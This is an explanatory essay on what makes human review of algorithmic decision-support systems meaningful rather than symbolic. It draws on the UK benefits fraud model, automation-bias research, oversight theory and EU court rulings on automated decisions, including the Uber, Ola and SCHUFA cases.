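# Meaningful human oversight and symbolic approval in decision-support systems

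## Decision-support systems and the people who check them

A decision-support system is software, with or without AI, that scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Benefit offices use such systems to pick out suspicious claims, banks to grade loan applicants, employers to sort CVs, hospitals to mark scans that need a second look, and police forces to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The provider is the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. The reviewer is the person who checks individual recommendations before they take effect.

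Many laws and company policies require a person to check a decision-support system and call this human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its outputs, its workings or the setting it runs in create a risk. The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A check can fail that test and still formally comply with the rule, as when a reviewer opens each case, agrees and signs, and every outcome is the same as it would have been without the review.

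### One benefit claim, from data to decision

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, granted 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025. It screens the requests with a machine learning model, which is software that derives its rules from past examples. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public transparency record of December 2025, describes the process. DWP built the model itself, so it is both the model's provider and its deployer.

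Before any claimant applies, DWP trains the model on earlier requests and their outcomes to identify which features of a claim went together with fraud. People choose the data and features, and they can refuse to put the model into use. When a new request arrives, the model uses the live claim data to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold go to a member of staff, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. Whoever sets the threshold has a good deal of power, because lowering it lets less fraud through but makes more honest people wait.

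Most discussion of human review concerns the next step, when the case appears on an employee's screen. The DWP employee sees no risk score and does not learn that the model flagged the case. DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated low-risk. The employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. Requests that no fraud control flags never reach this stage. DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions, yet in the same record it compares flagged requests with ones "approved automatically". The human check protects people the model flags from a wrongful refusal but does little about fraud the model misses.

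The flag affects the claimant before anyone has read the file. In a fairness assessment of the same model, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP found that the typical unflagged request was paid the same day, while the typical request that the model flagged and an employee approved took a day longer. A claimant whom the employee turns down gets no advance but can ask again or appeal. An appeal gives a person another chance to intervene, but only if the claimant starts it.

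The outcome then goes back into the model, as a diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows. DWP counts a flag as correct when the employee refuses the request, so a wrongful refusal enters the data as a correctly flagged fraud and can affect how the model scores later claimants.

The model scored about a million people in one year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament from the department's top official, reports that over three years staff refused around 7,000 of the requests the model flagged. An outsider would also need the total number of flagged requests to work out how often staff disagreed with the model, but DWP withholds figures on the scale of its use.

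### When advice amounts to a decision

Some systems decide the outcome themselves, as when an advance that isn't flagged is paid automatically, while others advise a person who takes the last step. The distinction matters because some legal protections cover only decisions that no human takes part in. But it describes the process on paper, and how that process works in practice depends on what the person does with the advice.

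In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog. The report argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

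Using people as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise fully automated process is usually called quasi-automation. The term and this definition come from Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019). In one of Wagner's cases, police officers at a border search passengers whom an algorithm has picked out from airline booking records. Officers may in theory ignore a tip, but Wagner argues that they hardly ever would, partly because border guards have on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and partly because the police need the searches carried out to test whether the algorithm works. Officers are still personally responsible for each search. The evidence for this case is thin because Wagner relies on conversations with people who know the work and has no count of ignored tips.

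Wagner's list of seven signs of quasi-automation is more useful. The person has little time, few qualifications for the task, heavy personal liability and little support. They must adapt to a system that should have been designed around them. They lack relevant information. They also lack agency, which for Wagner means both the authority to change the decision and a habit of doing so.

A high rate of agreement, the last of these signs, is a reason to check the other six but is not conclusive alone. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99 times in 100 and, from the outside, will look much like someone who never opens the file. According to EDPS, where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is running autonomously and design the oversight accordingly. On that view, the standard assurance that staff take every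 decision does little to show that oversight is meaningful. DWP was still giving that assurance in November 2026, when it was testing an AI model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, as reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### In, on and over the loop

In what engineers call a control loop, a system takes in data, acts, and then takes in the results. Three phrases describe a person's position in relation to this loop.

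- **In the loop:** nothing takes effect until a person acts. The employee who must approve or decline a flagged advance is in the loop.
- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. A supervisor who monitored the automatic payments as they went out, with a button to halt them, would be on the loop.
- **Over the loop:** a person decides whether the system runs at all, for which cases and with what settings. The officials who set the threshold or order retraining are over the loop.

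Usage varies. Some writers treat "over the loop" as a synonym for "on the loop", and others call the third position "in command". The phrases also don't indicate the quality of oversight, since someone who approves recommendations without examining them is as much "in the loop" as a careful reviewer.

### Checking cases and watching the system

A reviewer who sees one case at a time can miss faults that show up only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the task layer, where the system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, which they divide further. Their running example is a hospital tool for detecting bleeding in head scans. In *real-time oversight*, a radiologist corrects the tool's report on a particular patient before it does harm. In *systemic oversight*, someone monitors results across many patients, notices that the tool's accuracy is drifting, and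 has it retrained or changes how staff use it. In *compliance oversight*, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. One person may hold several of these roles. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake should be able to report it to someone with the power to fix it.

Oversight at the systemic layer can catch problems like the one DWP found in its Universal Credit model. In its fairness assessment, DWP compared age groups and found that the model was 2.8 times as likely to flag a request from someone aged 55 to 65 as from someone aged 35 to 44. Staff then refused the older group's flagged requests only 0.58 times as often as the younger group's, so the model was flagging older claimants more readily and with less reason. An employee reviewing one file at a time, without knowing which ones the model had flagged,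 could not have seen this. DWP decided to retrain the model and to keep using it in the meantime.

The results for nationality are harder to interpret. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff refused about the same share of flagged requests in both groups, so a flag was about as reliable for one group as for the other. But non-UK nationals were therefore also more than twice as likely to have a request held up and then approved. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model and closed the matter with no further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It offered reassurance partly on the grounds that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is weak reassurance about the gap, because other features of a claim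 can correlate with nationality and produce the same result. The IMA also saw classified data that it could not publish, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation, such as refusing an honest claimant because the system flagged the claim, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Researchers usually attribute it to people's wish to save effort, their belief that the machine's judgment is better than their own, and their tendency to try less hard when they share a task. Time pressure makes it worse. Expertise does not reliably prevent it, since radiologists of all experience levels showed the bias in a mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites.

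Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, an article on fraud detection in US federal agencies, calls such habits predictable features of how people decide under pressure, so it would be a mistake to treat them as laziness. Ugale wants agencies to design for them. DWP's practice of hiding the score is one such design, because employees cannot defer to a score they cannot see. But they also cannot examine the basis for the score or notice when it is poor.

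### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why people make poor monitors, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is older than any of these systems and discusses chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

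People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

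Taking over is no easier, because it calls for skills that fade without use. Operators learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results, and they recall this knowledge readily only if they use it often. They must also act when something has already gone wrong, without the feel for the plant's current state that comes from having been in control. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because people hardly ever step in.

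Bainbridge concludes that an operator who monitors a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". The organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to confirm that the computer is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its reasoning as it goes. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and has no good reason to prefer their own view when it differs from the computer's.

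The half-hour limit applies least to a benefits office, because each file requires a caseworker to make a decision rather than watch a dial. The argument about skill applies better, because staff who see mainly the cases a model selects get little practice with ordinary ones and may never find out whether a refusal was right. The impossible task is only partly impossible here, because a caseworker can often get information the system lacks by phoning the claimant or asking for a document. A reviewer who can use only the data the model has already processed is much closer to Bainbridge's operator.

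### Why keep a person involved

People who want a human in the process want it for different reasons, and an arrangement that serves one can be useless for another.

The most common reason for having people review a system's recommendations is to catch errors, and it is the easiest to test. It justifies reviewing every case only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Monitoring the system's overall results might prevent more harm for the same money.

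The argument for treating people individually is that rules drawn from past cases will miss what is unusual about a new one. Wagner quotes a Council of Europe study that describes discretion as a part of decision-making that "cannot be automated". A reviewer can exercise discretion only with access to facts outside the data and permission to act on them.

Dignity is a reason for human oversight that does not depend on accuracy. On this view, a person facing a serious decision is owed the attention of another person who can hear them out and give reasons, even if a machine would be right slightly more often. Statistical monitoring cannot meet that demand, however good it is, and neither can a reviewer who never deals with the claimant.

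Accountability requires somebody who can explain the decision and correct it. That person may well be a manager with power over the system, since a caseworker can seldom change the model that produced the recommendation. Wagner argues that a person's liability should match their real control, and suspects that some people are in the loop chiefly to reassure the public and to take the blame when the system fails, purposes that require only a signature.

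## What makes oversight meaningful or symbolic

The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. It defines "effective" oversight as having a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The difference matters little, and Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat the two words as synonyms in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*.

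Both definitions depend on results, which is a problem when a system performs well. If the system makes no mistakes for a month, nobody can improve its decisions, so by these definitions even an excellent reviewer provides no meaningful oversight that month. A reviewer who overrides decisions at random also counts as providing meaningful oversight if the overrides happen to improve them. A better definition must account for what the reviewer would have done in cases that never came up.

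### The counterfactual test

Human oversight is meaningful if human involvement would change the outcome when there is good reason to change it. A sign-off that would leave the outcome the same even then is symbolic approval.

A good reason may be a factual error (such as a wrong income figure), a fact missing from the data (such as a recent bereavement), or a rule that plainly doesn't fit the case. It must be one that someone doing the job properly could have found, or no reviewer would ever pass.

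The test has two halves:

- If there were good reason to change the recommendation, the outcome would change.
- If there were no good reason to change it, the outcome would stay as recommended.

One test of meaningful oversight is whether the reviewer would reject a recommendation if it were wrong and accept it if it were right. Without the second condition, a reviewer who overrode everything would pass. The test draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies this idea to machines and the people who use them. It describes an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.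 Similarly, a reviewer who approves every file with complete paperwork will have a good record only as long as the system's errors happen to fall on incomplete files.

No reviewer passes the test in every case, so passing is a matter of degree, and how reliable a reviewer must be depends on the stakes. Two rates estimate how well reviewers do on each half of the test. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations they correct, and the false override rate is the share of correct recommendations they change.

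*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a related test from computer science. It models a decision process as a program that sometimes pauses to ask a person a question. The question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and stopping the program with no output does not count as an output. The paper calls it trivial monitoring when a driver can only accept or reject a single proposed route, an endpoint action when the driver chooses from several routes at the end, and involved interaction when the driver settles the timing, the stops and the type of route along the way.

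Chiodo and colleagues' test leaves out the power to stop a system, though they accept that stopping one can be a crucial safety role. This seems too strict for decisions about people, since halting a wrongful arrest is about as large a change as a reviewer can make. The test is also too lenient here, because it covers whether a different answer would matter but not whether the reviewer would ever give one. A reviewer who has a working override button but never opens the file would pass, even though the approval is symbolic.

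### Four conditions for passing

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions that the person doing it needs to meet.

The person overseeing the system needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button provides only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default. They also need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. They need self-control, so that they can choose any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, as can a job too dull for any normal person to keep their mind on. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests.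 A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly lacks fitting intentions, but may fully meet the other three conditions.

Two cases show how oversight fails when one of these conditions is missing. In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against benefit recipients' reported income and sent debt notices. Staff had the power and understanding, at least in theory, to stop a wrong notice, but management set targets for the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS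 classes this as a failure of intentions, though management's intentions seem to have been most at fault.

Power and knowledge are clearly necessary conditions, although colleagues can share them, as when a caseworker who spots a problem passes it to a manager who can act. The need for the right intentions is more doubtful. A reviewer who cared nothing for claimants could still pass the counterfactual test if they earned a bonus for every genuine error they found and lost it for every false alarm. They would stop passing when the bonus stopped, which is a practical reason to want reviewers who care about the work. EDPS restates the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", explained as being able to override the system when appropriate. That is very close to causal power, and it leaves out the reviewer who can override the system but is too tired or distracted to do so.

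The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. The finding concerns how people felt, so it does not establish that they noticed less, but it suggests that taking away a reviewer's power may also weaken their grasp of the case.

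Sterz and colleagues claim that the four conditions are both necessary and jointly sufficient. EDPS calls them only necessary, which is the safer claim. A doctor may have the authority to override, all the relevant facts, a clear head and good intentions, and still weigh the facts wrongly and approve a bad recommendation. Sterz and colleagues could reply that this doctor lacked epistemic access, because in their account it includes knowing which action would reduce the risk. That reply works only because it makes knowing the right answer part of the condition. The four conditions are most useful for finding out why oversight fails, but whether it succeeds depends on how reviewers would respond to a wrong recommendation.

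### Five reviewers

If a decision-support system is always right, a careful caseworker and one who never opens the file can both have a perfect record of agreeing with it. Only the careful one provides meaningful oversight, because only that one would have caught an error. Baum and Laux (2026) make a similar point in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*: people who watch a system and decide not to step in leave its output unchanged, but they would have prevented a defective one.

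Meaningful oversight is hard to tell apart from symbolic oversight. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", to mean advertising a human in the loop who has no evident effect on decisions. By that standard, a careful caseworker whose checks don't visibly change decisions looks as bad as a careless one. It is still reasonable to expect the organisation to prove its claim, and it can test reviewers by planting known errors among the real cases and seeing who notices them.

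A loan officer who can override a system's recommendation but sees only a score provides symbolic oversight. The screen shows 31 out of 100 and a recommendation to decline. The officer has full authority to approve the loan, but if the score were wrong because the system had confused two people with the same name, the screen would look the same and the officer would still decline. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a description of this sort of job from the weapons debate: "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Knowing that the system does badly with, say, self-employed applicants would not help, because the officer cannot see which applicants are self-employed. Access to the application, or permission to ring the applicant, would make the oversight meaningful.

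An adviser may see everything relevant to a decision but work for an employer who penalises disagreement. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and an override that costs the adviser a bonus or leads to an awkward meeting is one of the latter. The adviser therefore still has causal power, but the penalty affects their intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after each override may stop people from overriding if they doubt they could justify it. The adviser will probably correct a glaring injustice but let a doubtful case go, which makes their oversight meaningful for large errors and symbolic for small ones.

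The power to override a system is only symbolic when staff are not allowed to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

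A hiring system might rank 400 applicants and pass 20 to a recruiter, who reads all 20 applications carefully and often disagrees with the ranking. Oversight is meaningful for those 20 people, but no human takes part in the decisions to reject the other 380. Whether oversight is meaningful therefore has to be judged for each decision, because a human can make the final choice about whom to hire while the system alone makes nearly all the rejections. Mistaken rejections are probably not rare among the 380. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a survey of executives in which 88% agreed that qualified candidates get screened out because their CVs don't match the job description exactly.

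Job applicants may not distinguish meaningful oversight from symbolic oversight. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems with randomly varied features. Respondents were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which AI made suggestions and a human decided than one in which AI decided alone. The advantage was still 25.7 points when AI screened applicants first and a human decided among those who passed, even though AI alone decides the outcome for applicants who fail the screen.

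Sterz and colleagues recommend preselection where a tool sets aside the evaluations that are obviously fair, leaving the reviewer more time for the rest. The shortlist is a problem because it hides the decisions most in need of checking.

Over a year, a radiologist learns that her hospital's scan-reading tool misses small bleeds in one region of the brain, and she always looks there. Then, overnight and without notice, the provider installs a new version that handles that region well but misses bleeds somewhere else. Her authority, alertness and motives are unchanged, but part of her knowledge is now false and she has no way of finding out. The update does little damage if she reads every scan in full before looking at the tool's result, but it may do a great deal if she works by compensating for the tool's known errors, as busy people do. Her success in checking the old version is little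 evidence that she can check the new one, so somebody has to warn her about the change or delay it until she is ready.

### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* recounts that the usual answer to ethical objections was to keep a person in or on the loop, but writers came to agree that this was not enough if the person had to supervise a machine working at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. To define "meaningful", Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They extend this theory from one person's mind to a system of people and machines, and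 derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The core idea, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) put it in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, is that a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would be different were the reason different. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who is unfit to make decisions at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

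Tracking resembles the counterfactual test but is broader. The reasons that count may be those of designers or lawmakers instead of the reviewer, so a system that faithfully applied a legislature's rules on benefits could be under meaningful human control even if nobody reviewed cases. Control is also compatible with bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war and is fully in control of the unlawful attack. By the same logic, a deployer that deliberately tunes its system to refuse valid claims is in control of it. The counterfactual test rules this case out because it requires *good* reasons, but people can then dispute which reasons are good.

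A system can also respond to some human reasons and miss others. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly at every moment but does not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A reviewer may likewise check that each figure in a file is correct but never ask whether refusing the claimant serves the purpose of the benefit.

Unlike the counterfactual test, tracing offers a way to find out who should have prevented a failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that using it properly is the commanders' job, and commanders who accept that job but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only half of the tracing requirement, so nobody satisfies it. The same can happen between a provider and a deployer. In the case of the overnight update, the engineers know what has changed,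 but the radiologist signs the report.

Tracking and tracing are influential conditions, but a review of research on AI in health care, *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, found no consistent account of which conditions are essential. Tracing appeared in 17 of the records the review analysed, and tracking in 12.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux restate the difference between being in the loop and on the loop in terms of causes. A person in the loop has a *constitutive* role, as a gate that every decision must pass through. A person on the loop has a *corrective* role, as a switch that can prevent or change a decision the process would otherwise produce. The difference can be small in practice. A human is a gate if the system acts only after they approve, but a switch if it waits thirty seconds for a veto and acts when none comes.

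They then argue that oversight is by nature corrective. A person can give mandatory sign-offs all day without judging anything. So an official whose signature is legally required may not be overseeing the system, while a colleague who has no sign-off role but monitors the results and can intervene may be. Their definition requires an overseer to be systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks it creates.

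A gatekeeper is not an overseer merely by being a gatekeeper, but Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles. They can therefore accept that a caseworker who must approve each refusal, and examines each one properly, would pass the counterfactual test. They worry, however, that the roles conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates but must also correct unfairness in the ranking, which is possible only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper. Baum and Laux would add an independent overseer higher up, who checks patterns across many decisions.

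They also identify a subtler way to lose the ability to disagree. A clinician who works for years with a system that predicts which intensive-care patients will deteriorate may come to judge danger by the system's criteria. The clinician may still catch a glaring error but is badly placed to catch errors they now share with the system. None of the four conditions is obviously missing in this case, which is another reason to doubt that the list is sufficient.

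### When a human decision never changes the result

The counterfactual test may seem to overemphasize outcomes if dignity is a reason to involve humans regardless of accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for humans besides correction, including justifying decisions, protecting dignity and slowing a process down.

Much of this is compatible with the counterfactual test. An official who listens, thinks and agrees with the system every time still passes the test if they would have disagreed when the person in front of them gave good reason. The objection holds only for an official who could not change the result whatever they heard. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) calls this kind of role "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older technology, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. Its example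 is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who turns away a driver for having a digital insurance card instead of a paper one, and has no authority to make an exception.

They do see dignity as a reason to keep a human face on some automated processes, since many people think a grave medical prognosis should come from a person, however the doctors arrived at it. But they also warn that a human presence can make people believe they can intervene when they cannot. Someone who spends their effort persuading a clerk who cannot change the decision may miss an appeal that could have worked.

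The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the objection some support. A right of appeal, an independent bias audit and the option of asking for a human from the start did not become more attractive as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. They should have if applicants valued safeguards only for correcting errors. Human involvement mattered more than any of these, and moved choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Its value did not rise with errors either, but a statistical test could not confirm that the value was steady, so the evidence is weakest for the feature at issue here. The respondents were also choosing between systems in which a human "decides", and were not asked about a human who lacks the power to decide.

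In older research that Wang and colleagues cite, people judged a procedure fairer when they had their say, even if they spoke too late to affect the decision. This finding is harder to reconcile with the counterfactual test. It is a good reason to let people speak to someone, but poor evidence that the conversation protects them, since people can feel fairly treated by a process that has wronged them. A deployer that offers a conversation after the decision is final should tell people that the official can explain the decision but cannot change it, and should not count the conversation as a check on the system.

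## What the law counts as real human involvement

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an official who cannot change the decision also does not count as real human involvement. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such effects can include a refused benefit, a rejected online loan application or a lost job opportunity. If a human plays a real part in the decision, it is not "solely" automated and the article does not apply.

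The main guide to the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's privacy regulators wrote together. The guidelines treat Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains, with exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A deployer that uses an exception must offer safeguards, such as the right to human intervention and the right to challenge the decision. Putting a person into the process removes both the ban and the required safeguards, so a deployer has an obvious motive to have someone sign off on decisions.

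The Article 29 Working Party says that deployers cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The deployer's data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's rights, should also record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

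The guidelines' example of sham involvement is someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result". That phrase could describe a reviewer who has never changed a result or one who never would. Only the second fails the counterfactual test, but it is also harder to prove in court that a reviewer would never change a result.

Under the guidelines, the exception for contracts may cover an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications and needs software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The employer still has to justify the rejections as automated decisions and offer the safeguards, even if a recruiter reads the shortlist carefully.

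### The Uber drivers

The best-known ruling on token involvement concerns drivers who lost their Uber accounts. Uber used software to detect possible fraud, and its Operational Risk team handled the results. Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver, according to *March 2021*, a case summary from WageIndicator, a foundation that collects labour law. Four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud went to court. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's process included meaningful human involvement, so the deactivations were not solely automated.

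On the same day, however, the court ordered Ola, a rival app, to explain to its drivers the logic behind a fully automated decision. It was the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The word "solely" matters because, if Uber's employees counted as real reviewers, its drivers could not use the rules on automated decisions to demand an explanation.

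If both Uber employees must agree to deactivate a driver's account, either one can prevent it. This makes the procedure look stricter than most, but it protects the driver only if at least one of them examines the case. If each assumes the other has checked it, the second employee adds no protection.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding on 4 April 2023. Uber claimed that staff in Kraków had manually investigated each case the software flagged. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court Chambers, a set of barristers connected with the case, also reports that the court rejected Uber's argument that humans were in the loop and treated the decisions as solely automated.

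The decision rested largely on what Uber could not show. Nobody from the company had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had called a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then made its decision based on that conversation. The court did not rule out that the Kraków staff had opened every file, but it put the burden of showing this on Uber. That is surely right, since a driver in London or Lisbon has no way to find out what happened at a desk in Kraków.

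A conversation with the driver matters because the driver is the person most likely to know a fact that the records leave out. A team that never asks can correct errors in how the software read the data but will miss most errors in the data itself. Still, a reviewer might spot a false fraud signal from trip records alone, and some frauds are so plain that no explanation would help.

The court also ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the personal data behind the deactivations, so they could check whether it was accurate. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

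In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000, a far larger penalty on an easier question. The fine concerned events between 2018 and 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that Uber suspended accounts for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed accounts for low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, and there is no final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

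Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber replied that its policies include human reviews. Even if they do, those reviews may come too late for temporary suspensions. A driver whose account is blocked cannot earn, so the suspension itself does harm. A person who looks at the fraud signal afterwards can shorten that harm but took no part in the decision to suspend. For a regulator who takes this view, the timing of the review matters as much as its quality.

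### When the score is the decision

The law can also treat an earlier step as the decision, even when a company keeps a human at the last one. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information while the bank made the decision.

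The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people could be left without an explanation, because the agency could refuse to give one on the grounds that it had decided nothing, and the lender did not know how the score worked. The ruling places Article 22's duties on the provider of the score, which can explain how it works.

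It is unclear how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. In SCHUFA's case, the German court that referred the question had noted that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. This agreement rate is imperfect evidence, because banks might agree with an accurate score for good reasons. A loan officer could read each application, call people when something looks wrong, and still follow the score 97 times in 100. That officer provides meaningful oversight by the counterfactual test, but may also "draw strongly" on the score. If so, the score counts as an automated decision even though the human review is good. This is reasonable, since the applicant still needs an explanation of the score, but it makes SCHUFA mainly a test of reliance and a poor guide to whether the reviewer is any good.

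The Amsterdam court had already taken a similar position in the Ola appeal eight months earlier, when it treated Ola's "fraud probability score" for drivers, among other things, as an automated decision.

California considered a similar rule and dropped it. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed to regulate technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. The agency removed this provision in May 2025 after broad criticism (Faegre Drinker, 2025), and the final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. In its published replies to comments, the agency defended the narrower definition against complaints that it was still too broad (CPPA, *FSOR Appendix B*). The draft rules would have covered the bank whose loan officer reads every file but follows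 the score 97 times in 100, while the final rules probably do not.

DWP's fraud model for benefit advances does not fit either approach well. Employees never see the risk score, so they cannot use it when they approve or refuse a request. But the model alone determines whose request waits for an employee. The wait is typically one extra day, which is much less serious than a lost income and may not be significant enough for the law to apply. It still matters to someone who has applied because they have no money. British courts can take account of SCHUFA but need not follow it.

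### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 22 no longer applies once a deployer adds a genuine reviewer, but the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems even when a person already makes every final decision. These systems include many of those used for benefits, hiring, credit and policing. The Act's requirements begin with the provider, who has to build a system that people can oversee.

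Article 14(1) requires systems to be designed, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

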